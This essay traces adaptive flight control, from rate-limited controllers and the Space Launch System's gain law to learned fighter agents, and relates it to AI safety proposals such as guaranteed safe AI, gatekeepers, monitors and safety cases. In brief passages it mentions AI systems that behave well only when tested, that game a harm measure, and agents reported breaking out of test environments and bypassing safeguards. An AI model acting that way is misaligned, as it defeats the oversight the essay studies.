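Annaswamy and Lavretsky later studied rate limits with two colleagues in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio et al., 2019). They note that designers often account for how far a control surface can move but ignore how fast it can move, even though rate limits contributed to crashes during the development of Sweden's Gripen fighter.

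Their controller contains a simple model of the actuator, which ensures that it never sends a command the real one cannot follow. If u is the deflection that the adaptive law wants and u_p is the command that the controller actually sends, then

u_p′ = limit[(u − u_p)/τ]

where τ is a short time constant and "limit" cuts the result off at the greatest permitted speed. (The controller first cuts u off at the end of the surface's travel.) Suppose the X-15's tail is at zero, the law wants 15 degrees and τ is 0.05 seconds. The formula calls for 300 degrees per second, but the limit allows 26. The surface starts to move as if the law had asked for only 1.3 degrees, so the controller records a shortfall of 13.7 and removes its effect from the error before adapting.

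This takes more work than the correction for travel. The actuator model adds an integration between the control and the response, which raises the relative degree from 1 to 2, so the simplest Lyapunov law no longer works. Gaudio and colleagues compensate by adding lead to the control signal. Their design also scales all the controls down in proportion when several exceed their limits. That would have been useful on the X-15, where the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll.

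The first simulation was of an F-16 with its pitching moments cut by 75%. With no actuator limits, an adaptive controller restored good tracking, but it moved the elevator at more than 200 degrees per second. Under the real limit of 60 degrees per second, it became unstable. The corrected version stayed stable, and its accumulated error, measured against the unlimited case, was about half that of the non-adaptive baseline. The second simulation was of an unstable hypersonic aircraft at Mach 6 with half its control effectiveness gone and its centre of gravity slightly too far back. The uncorrected adaptive controller was again unstable, and the corrected one worked.

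These results are a reason for caution about the 2008 claim, because a controller with a stability proof for unlimited actuators failed when the actuators had limits. In the F-16's pitch test, the elevator couldn't move fast enough, so correcting only for its limited travel would probably have helped little.

The new proof guarantees stability only under certain conditions. The designer must know bounds on the uncertainties, which have to be constant, and the commands must not be too large. The aircraft and the adaptive parameters must also start close enough to where they should be. Gaudio and colleagues point out that no controller can remove this last condition for every unstable aircraft. A simple example shows why. Let

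y′ = y + v

where the control v can never exceed 1 in either direction. If y is above 1, it keeps rising even with v at −1. If the control starts at zero and takes T seconds to reach its limit, the largest recoverable y is

(1 − e^(−T)) / T

which is 0.63 for one second and 0.25 for four. A slower actuator thus shrinks the range of upsets from which any controller can recover, whatever its adaptive law.

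If an aircraft is stable on its own, its motion stays bounded from any starting point because its controls are bounded. This guarantees little to a pilot, since a limit cycle is also bounded.

Gaudio and colleagues did not simulate the X-15, which would have been a hard case for their controller. The actuators in their examples were two to four times faster than those on the X-15's tail. The X-15's mechanical stick also let the pilot use up actuator speed that the controller needed. The proof assumes constant control effectiveness, but the X-15's changed as dynamic pressure rose steeply after the spin.

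## On what evidence do adaptive and learned controllers fly today?

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions, first flew on 16 November 2022. Its steering system included a controller that adjusted its own gain in flight. Jeb Orr helped design the controller and also worked on the 2014 review of the X-15 accident, which NASA commissioned partly to see which lessons applied to the new rocket. NASA had no stability proof for the whole controller, so it relied on tight limits, several partial analyses and flight tests. The learned agents that now fly fighter jets are backed by less mathematical analysis, and they fly with safety pilots aboard.

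### The gain law of the Space Launch System

The rocket steers by swivelling its engines. A conventional controller, with gains that engineers scheduled before launch, works out how far to swivel them. The adaptive part multiplies most of that command by a factor k_T, one for each axis, which is normally 1. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, gave the original rule in 2012:

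k_T = 0.5 + k_a

dk_a/dt = a e² (1 − k_a/1.5) − α k_a y_s − β (k_T − 1)

Here e measures how far the rocket's attitude and turning rate depart from those of a reference model. The signal y_s measures fast oscillation in the engine command. The controller computes it by filtering out the slow part of the command, squaring the rest and averaging the result.

The first term raises the gain when the rocket follows its model poorly, and weakens as k_a approaches its limit of 1.5. The second lowers the gain when the command oscillates. The third, a leakage term, returns k_T to 1. Orr and VanZwieten set β to 0.05 per second, so when the model-following error and the oscillation are both small, any departure from 1 shrinks to 37% of its size every 20 seconds.

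The other settings (a = 500, α = 50,000) make the rule quite sensitive. If angles are in radians, a steady attitude error of 1.4 degrees is enough to hold k_T at 1.5 when nothing oscillates. When there is no error, an engine command that oscillates by only 0.08 degrees each way holds k_T at 0.75.

VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe the simpler form that flew:

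k_T = filter[limit(1 + K_e y_e − K_s y_s)]

The signal y_e measures the error, K_e and K_s are constants, "limit" keeps the result within a set range, and "filter" smooths it. The 1 serves the same purpose as the leakage term. This version also removes any constant error first, so a steady offset cannot keep the gain raised.

The oscillation term in the SLS controller came from the X-15 and from the system planned for Dyna-Soar. But the X-15's MH-96 raised the gain whenever it detected no oscillation, which brought the aircraft close to instability. On the SLS, a lack of oscillation lets the gain return to 1, the value engineers designed the rest of the controller around.

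Orr and VanZwieten write that this change, along with digital filters that do not saturate, eliminates the failure modes of the X-15's controller. This is convincing for the electrical saturation that kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, but less clear for slow actuators. On the X-15, the actuators' rate limit produced an oscillation much slower than the gain changer was designed to detect. The 2012 design for the SLS detected oscillations above about 0.3 cycles per second, so a slower one might count as tracking error and raise the gain. The upper limit on the gain would not prevent this error, but it would limit how far the gain could rise.

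### Gain limits and classical margins

Many rockets are aerodynamically unstable, so the gain must be high enough to keep them upright but low enough to avoid oscillation. Designers normally keep the gain at least 6 decibels, or a factor of about two, from either limit, a distance called the gain margin. NASA restricted k_T to between 0.5 and 2 to match this margin. If the rocket behaves as expected and has the full margin, it stays stable at any constant k_T in that range.

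Adaptive laws derived from Lyapunov functions usually add a correction to the command. Orr and VanZwieten multiplied the command instead, because the effect on the gain margin is then easy to predict. But their adaptive controller uses the margin that normally protects against modelling errors. A multiplier (k_T) of 2 could bring a rocket with exactly the required margin to the verge of oscillation.

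A varying gain can destabilize a system that is stable at every constant gain, as the MIT rule's stability chart showed. NASA therefore used the circle criterion, which gives a range within which the gain can vary in any way without causing instability. The test is conservative, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes what each method could and could not show. The table combines its findings with the 2023 account.

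| Method | Finding | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof | The error-driven and leakage terms push the system towards stability | Omits the oscillation term and the limits on actuators and gain |
| Describing functions | How the oscillation term responds to vibrations of different frequencies | An approximation, not a proof |
| Circle criterion | A safe range for a varying gain | Ignores how the adaptive law actually moves the gain |
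| Simulated stability margins | About 5 decibels of extra gain margin on average, a factor of 1.8 | Costs about 5 degrees of phase margin, against a guideline of 30 |
| Random simulations | Little effect on performance | The adaptive part hardly acts |
| 48 "stressing cases" | Better stability far outside the expected conditions | Someone has to think of each failure first |

The proof covers a modified version of the law. In the version the assessors first received, one error signal drove the gain, while the gain multiplied a different error signal, and no Lyapunov proof exists for that arrangement. The assessors recommended changes, and the SLS programme largely adopted them. But the oscillation term still has no proof, and VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no technique that could supply one.

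Random simulations were also less useful than usual. Each run varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings, but the conventional controller handled all the expected combinations, so the adaptive part had little to do. Engineers therefore designed the stressing cases specifically to make it fail.

In an early simulation, Orr and VanZwieten tripled the aerodynamic force that tips the rocket over and added a strong wind shear. The conventional controller lost control of the rocket, but the adaptive one raised k_T to about 1.5 and kept it stable. In another simulation, the rocket's main bending vibration was 30% slower than expected, and the sensors picked it up twice as strongly. The conventional controller amplified the vibration until the structure would probably have failed. The adaptive controller cut k_T almost to 0.5, and the rocket survived.

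The second case resembles the loss of a Conestoga rocket in 1995. According to the 2023 account, its designers had the frequency of a bending vibration wrong, so the controller and the structure drove each other into a limit cycle, which used up the hydraulic fluid that moved the nozzles. The same account cites a review of launches from 1990 to 2002, which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of the failures that began in other systems. That figure covers every kind of advanced guidance and control, so it is weak evidence for the benefit of adapting a gain that can at most double or halve.

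### From an F/A-18 to Artemis

In 2013 NASA tested the SLS software on a piloted F/A-18 fighter. A second controller made the aircraft respond as sluggishly as the rocket, and the pilots repeatedly flew a path that imitated a launch. NASA reports more than 100 such trajectories, while the 2023 account gives 95 in one place and over 100 in another.

The tests covered normal launches and severe faults. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, reports that the adaptive controller suppressed a structural vibration that the engineers had deliberately made unstable. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by Hanson, Miller and colleagues, looks for harmful interactions between the changing gain and a pilot steering by hand. This was a sensible check because pilots' commands had caused the MH-96 to adjust its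 gain wrongly. The flights exposed the software to real sensors and a real structure, but the F/A-18 was imitating a model of the rocket, so the tests could not reveal mistakes in that model.

In *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage Thrust Vector*, Wall, Russell and colleagues (2023) report that a ground firing of the Space Launch System's core stage revealed friction in the joints on which the engines swivel. NASA had assumed since the Space Shuttle that this friction was negligible, and had left it out of the models used for flight control. The actuators control the position of a piston, not the engine, so when the piston moves slightly, friction can hold the engine still while the structure bends.

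Friction therefore weakens and delays only small commands, whereas a rate limit delays only large ones. An oscillation caused by friction tends to stay small, because the controller becomes effective again as the oscillation grows. Under pessimistic assumptions, the simulations predicted a limit cycle of about 0.1 degrees at 0.1 to 0.2 cycles per second after the boosters separated. NASA checked its effects on the structure, the hydraulics and stage separation, and accepted the risk.

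During the Artemis I launch, the adaptive gain generally stayed within 10% of its normal value. The main exception was in yaw, between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out and pushing unequally. Even then, the gain stayed within the range predicted in simulation. The roll gain was more active than expected later in the ascent, which VanZwieten and colleagues attributed to friction. Wall and colleagues also saw a small, persistent oscillation with about the predicted period, though not a clear limit cycle.

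Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptive part of the controller does no harm on a normal launch. The rocket was never in trouble, so the flight provides almost no evidence that the adaptive part would save a rocket that was.

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA (2026) reported that the rocket met its objectives and put the spacecraft accurately on course, but its early assessment does not cover the adaptive gain. If the controller was active on that flight, a normal launch would again have required little adaptation.

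### Learned controllers in flight

The SLS controller changes one number per axis and gradually undoes each change. A learned controller has far more parameters and keeps what it has learned. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew neural networks on a modified F-15 in the 2000s, with the aircraft's conventional controller as a backup.

NASA's later Learn-to-Fly project, in which the aircraft builds its own aerodynamic model, did not use a neural network. Snyder and colleagues tested the system on a small uncrewed aircraft. A safety pilot took off by radio control, flew through a range of conditions, including stalls, and then switched on an autonomous mode that flew the aircraft back and forth between two points. The pilot also landed it. The pilot's commands went straight to the control surfaces, bypassing the learning controller. Despite the project's performance bounds,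 a safety pilot remained ready to take over through this simpler path.

The best-known learned agents have flown on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and test new software. In 2023 an agent flew it in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that an agent flew the X-62A the following year with Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, aboard, reaching more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing another jet.

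The Air Force announced its latest results in August 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April, AI agents flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). The aircraft followed the AI's commands "within user limits", according to *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026).

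The 27 intercepts show that the agents can do the task, but not how reliably. An agent that failed one time in ten would still have about a 6% chance of completing 27 intercepts in a row. The total also does not show how many attempts failed.

Similar agents now fly less specialized aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control at any time. The kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged, which suggests that the agent decides where to fly in the pilot's place while the F-16's ordinary control system still keeps the aircraft stable. James Valpiani, the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform and how far people can trust them.

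The X-62A, which still carries safety pilots, will make more flights. The Air Force wanted three research projects for the aircraft in the 2027 and 2028 financial years and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from October.

### When a backup has to take over

A backup controller can make a system safe even if nobody has proved anything about the learned controller. In one version, called run-time assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to a simple, trusted controller while the aircraft can still recover.

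The unstable system from the discussion of rate limits shows how early the monitor has to act:

y′ = y + v

With v limited to 1 in either direction, a backup that sets v to −1 immediately can recover from any positive y below 1. Now suppose that the monitor needs T seconds to notice a problem and switch. In the worst case the learned controller holds v at +1 all that time, and 1 + y grows by a factor of e^T. The monitor therefore has to start the switch while

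y < 2e^(−T) − 1

The boundary is 0.81 for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.21 for a delay of 0.5 seconds. Beyond 0.69 seconds it is below zero, so the backup may be too late even if the trouble starts when y is zero.

This calculation does not involve the learned controller, so the controller could be a neural network of any size and could even keep learning. The engineer needs an accurate model of the aircraft, the limits of its actuators and the delay. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee fails, just as the proofs of 1980 failed when the designer's equations left out a fast part of the plant. A cautious boundary also reduces performance, because the monitor will sometimes interrupt a controller that is working correctly.

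A safety pilot who took a second to react could not guarantee a recovery in a system as unstable as this one. Pilots can still protect against an agent that chooses a bad course, as long as a conventional controller keeps the aircraft stable. If a learned controller had to stabilize the aircraft itself, the backup would probably have to be automatic. The pilot also needs a warning that something is wrong, and Michael Adams had none when the MH-96's gain stuck at its maximum.

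### Approval for ordinary aircraft

The X-62A is a military test aircraft and NASA approves its own rockets, but a manufacturer putting machine learning into a civil aircraft has to satisfy an aviation authority. For the most serious failures on airliners, the usual target is about one per billion flight hours, or one in more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. No test programme can measure a rate that low, so authorities also examine how engineers developed the system. They expect the engineers to write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them.

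Machine learning does not fit this process well. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes its functions as inferred from data, not "hard-coded from requirements". An engineer can state what a whole neural network should do, but cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, its terms for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under its approach, called learning assurance, EASA asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete ways for manufacturers to comply.

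EASA's guidance covers models that the developer finishes training and freezes before approval, and defers those that keep learning in service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

It is reasonable to draw the line between frozen models and models that keep learning, because a frozen model is the same in flight as when the authority examined it. If the model keeps learning, the evidence applies only to the starting version, and the authority also has to judge the rule by which the model changes and the data it might encounter.

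A frozen network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, says that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for such a network. The harder problem is predicting the network's output for inputs that nobody has tested. Freezing does not solve that problem or guarantee stability. A controller's outputs affect its next inputs, so a frozen network that does well on recorded data could still make an aircraft oscillate.

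EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The first edition covers models that developers train before certification and excludes learning in service. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), their joint committee dates from 2019 and had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions by 2025.

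The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE at one point planned to publish it by the end of 2025. By August 2025, when EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment, the committee's target had moved to June 2026 (EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, will take longer. It is a common way to train agents for air combat. EUROCAE plans a separate report on it, with a target date of June 2027, that will include an analysis of the gaps in ED-324.

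The distinction between frozen and learning models does not settle how an authority should treat a controller like the one on the SLS. Its gain changes in flight, but the rule for changing it is fixed, the range is narrow and the gain returns to 1. An authority could reasonably assess it as ordinary software with one bounded variable per axis. Learn-to-Fly's controller would be much harder to approve, because it rebuilds its model in flight and keeps the result.

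## How far does the lesson carry over to AI systems that learn?

Developers of modern AI systems are in some ways where flight-control engineers were in the 1950s. They build systems that learn and test them, but mostly cannot prove how they will behave. The history of adaptive control suggests an argument about this:

1. Engineers flew adaptive controllers before anyone understood their stability.
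2. The controllers worked in most tests.
3. They then failed in a combination of conditions that nobody had tested.
4. Theory later made adaptive control dependable.
5. People should therefore not rely on powerful learning systems until comparable theory exists for them.

Control theorists come closest to defending this argument. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, discuss recent work on learning alongside the history of adaptive control. They warn that learning algorithms in physical machines need the safety bounds of control theory, "or failures could be catastrophic". Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants formal control theory to be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

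The most detailed case for proofs takes its history from bridges, not the X-15. According to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. (Better materials and inspection presumably helped too.)

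### How well the history fits

Engineers did fly both the MH-96 and the MIT rule before analysing them. But the failure on Adams's flight was not entirely new. NASA (2015) describes the MH-96 as "successfully proven on previous flights", yet on at least one of those flights the gain had run far above its critical value and the pilot had briefly lost control in roll. The danger was clear without a stability theory. Requiring engineers to explain and fix every such incident before the next flight might have done as much good as a proof. A stability proof also would not have covered the electrical fault that started the accident, which was in an experiment outside the controller, or the oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine, to which Orr and colleagues partly attribute the accident.

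Designers learned from theory why adaptive controllers had failed and which quantities to limit, but theory alone did not make adaptive control dependable. The first general proofs left out the fast dynamics that every real machine has. NASA's Space Launch System flies without a proof for its whole adaptive controller, and relies on a narrow range of gains, partial analyses and tests. The history therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that developers should know, from a proof or by other means, what keeps a learning system safe and under what conditions that protection would fail.

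### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues go further with a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For an autopilot, the world model might be the equations of flight with limits on the uncertain terms, and the specification might be that the aircraft never exceeds a certain load.

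The verifier does not have to understand the AI system's inner workings. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action.

They argue mainly that testing relies on strong assumptions. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Testers would need about three million failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

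Some AI systems, unlike a tail actuator, might also recognize when they are being tested and behave well only then. In this respect, the case for proofs is stronger for AI than it was for the X-15.

The proposed guarantee is still conditional. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

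(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, its chance of running without failure is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

Max Tegmark, another co-author, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. His own demonstration is much smaller. A program examined a neural network that had learned to add numbers, rewrote what the network had learned as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly.

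### A proof about a model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks that using a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality, and would prefer developers to spend that effort working out what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees.

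Adaptive control supports this, since the correct proofs in Rohrs's examples no longer applied once the system included a fast part that the equations had left out. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model has to be true but does not have to be exact. For example, a proof could rest on a model that states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Robust adaptive control deals with the problem in much the same way, by using limits on disturbances instead of their exact values.

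Caution reduces performance, as with the dead zone, which tolerated small errors to prevent drift. If the limits have to be very wide, the proof may hold only for a system that does almost nothing. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, calls the claim that such models can be both true and informative "risible" and the whole programme "vaporware". That seems too sweeping, since engineers have such models for aircraft and power grids, though they have nothing similar for a conversation.

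A dispute about DNA synthesis shows how a proof can still leave people to judge what is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that machines for synthesizing DNA should be provably unable to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on an approved list. That is feasible, but a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences to approve, without help from the proof.

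### Monitors, limits and backups

Both sides want some of the engineering that made adaptive control usable. Ammann recommends a monitor and a backup controller, as in run-time assurance, with the monitor also checking whether the model still matches the real world. In one version, called black-box simplex, a verifier checks repeatedly, as the system runs, that for the next two steps or so it will stay in a state from which the backup could recover. This is much easier than proving that the advanced controller is safe in the long run, which black-box simplex doesn't require.

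Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but combining a guarantee with monitoring still makes engineering sense, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks.

Fighter aircraft already fly with limits of this kind. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers validated it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine learning in 2022. The same limits apply however an agent learned to fly, because they are based on what the aircraft can survive.

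Such a list is harder to draw up for a general AI agent. A developer can deny it access to a bank account or the open internet, and those limits resemble the ones on the X-62A. But the same email can be helpful or harmful depending on who receives it, and no limit on a measured quantity separates the two.

### The missing tracking error

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They say that writing safety specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers but gets harder as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure of harm may work well until a system starts to optimize for it, after which the system can score low on the measure and still cause harm. Ammann concedes that the approach does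 not suit chatbots and recommends it for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains.

An adaptive controller does not have this problem, because its designer supplies a reference model and the tracking error says at every moment how far the aircraft is from it. Perrier shows what a counterpart for AI might look like in a deliberately simple model. Let w be the list of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers), u the change that training makes to them and y a safety score, such as the toxicity of the network's answers. Without noise,

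w_next = w − u,  y = c·w

where c lists how strongly each weight affects the score. If the target is y*, the difference y − y* serves as the tracking error. A developer could choose

u = a(y − y*)c / (c·c)

and each step of training would then multiply the error by 1 − a. With a at 0.5, the error halves every time.

y measures toxicity only on the examples the developer has. The weights matter differently in other situations, where the score is z = d·w for some other list d. Whenever training lowers y by 1, it changes z by −(d·c)/(c·c). If that change is +0.5, then as the measured toxicity falls from 8 to its target of 2, the unmeasured toxicity rises by 3, while the developer sees a tracking error of zero. Similarly, a flight controller can have the wrong settings and show no error under a steady command, but its error reappears as soon as the pilot moves the stick.

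The 2025 essay *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* draws a more hopeful lesson from control theory. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The essay argues that alignment theorists have been too pessimistic because they assume developers must give a system exactly the right values at the start, when feedback could correct errors along the way.

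The mathematics supports this up to a point. Let x be the distance from the intended values and r the rate at which they drift. Without correction, x grows forever. With feedback of strength K,

x′ = r − Kx

and x settles at r/K, which strong feedback can make as small as one likes. But if the measurement of x is wrong by a constant amount b, the system settles at r/K − b, and no amount of feedback reduces b. The hopeful argument thus needs a trustworthy measurement of a system's values, and strong feedback from a misleading signal is roughly what went wrong on the X-15.

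### Billions of parameters

The MH-96 adjusted one gain per axis. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proofs about the weights, but a weaker objection to a gatekeeper, which checks only the model's proposed actions.

Size is not the only obstacle. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that when adaptive controllers contain deep neural networks, designers usually let only the last layer adapt, because stability proofs become very difficult if the hidden layers change too. A small example shows why. Suppose a controller must cancel an unknown effect f(θ) and uses an estimate θ̂ of the parameter, so that

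e′ = −e + f(θ) − f(θ̂)

Take V = (e² + (θ̂ − θ)²)/2 and the adaptive law θ̂′ = es, where s is the slope of f at θ̂. Then

V′ = −e² + e[f(θ) − f(θ̂) + (θ̂ − θ)s]

A weight in the last layer multiplies a signal, so f is a straight line, the bracket is zero and the proof works. A weight in a hidden layer acts through curved functions. If f(θ) = θ², for example, the bracket becomes (θ̂ − θ)². With an error of 0.5 and an estimate that is too high by 1, V′ is +0.25, so V rises. The usual proof therefore no longer works, though the controller may still be stable.

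The stability problem arises in networks that keep learning while they act. A language model with frozen weights does not have this problem, so the X-15's runaway gain is a poor analogy for such a model in use. The analogy fits training better, at least when a system learns from the results of its own actions.

### How soon a failure shows

The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its tail began to oscillate, whereas a flaw that an AI system introduces into a company's software might stay hidden for months. This makes testing less reliable for AI, since a clean test may only mean nobody has noticed the failure yet. But a slow failure also leaves more time to act than the seven seconds Adams had.

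Some failures of adaptive control were slow and hidden as well. In one of Rohrs's simulations, the error shrank for more than ten minutes while the gain drifted towards instability. But an engineer who suspected trouble could have compared the gain with its critical value. AI developers can inspect every weight in a network, yet they have no agreed measure of how close it is to behaving badly.

### Safety cases

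AI developers have mainly offered tests instead of proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how developers rely on independent testing and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These tests find faults that developers can fix, but they cannot show that no faults remain. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

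A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It demands more than a set of test results, but it doesn't have to include a proof. NASA's argument for the Space Launch System's controller was much like a safety case, since it drew on several kinds of evidence, each with known gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide safety cases that quantify the risk, and they accept test results as part of the evidence.

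Some safety arguments rest on what a system cannot do. The AI company Anthropic created AI Safety Levels, which match precautions to a system's abilities. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues judged that many language models were at the second level, where a system shows early signs of dangerous abilities but the risks still seem bounded.

The argument that an AI system is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding as models improve. Similarly, the MH-96's minimum gain was found to be safe only up to a certain dynamic pressure, but nobody can say where the corresponding limit is for AI.

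Outsiders also need a way to check a developer's argument. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation. The committee reports that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

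### Cheap proofs

Formal verification used to require scarce specialists, and Ammann says that work like seL4, a fully verified operating-system core, had been too laborious to do on a large scale. AI is changing that. Ammann reports that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% in one year. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

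Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed its plans partly for this reason. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led, was going to fund machine learning research as well as tools for writing and checking specifications. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it dropped the machine learning part because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* reports that the £18 million set aside for that part went to the tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the next applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where it is much easier to state what a system must do than for a chatbot.

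Some obstacles may remain even if proofs become easier to produce. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A gatekeeper can respond by refusing any action that arrives without a proof, so that hard cases make the system less useful but not less safe.

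In adaptive control, a proof checker can catch errors in reasoning but not wrong assumptions. It would have found the errors in Monopoli's 1974 stability arguments sooner than Feuer and Morse did. But it would have accepted the proofs that Rohrs's examples undermined, because the only errors in those proofs were in their assumptions.

Quick proofs could still help with assumptions indirectly. An engineer who can get a new proof in an hour can repeat it with a slower actuator or a larger disturbance and learn which assumption matters most. Someone then has to measure the real machine, as NASA did when it learned about the friction in its rocket's engine joints from a firing on the ground.
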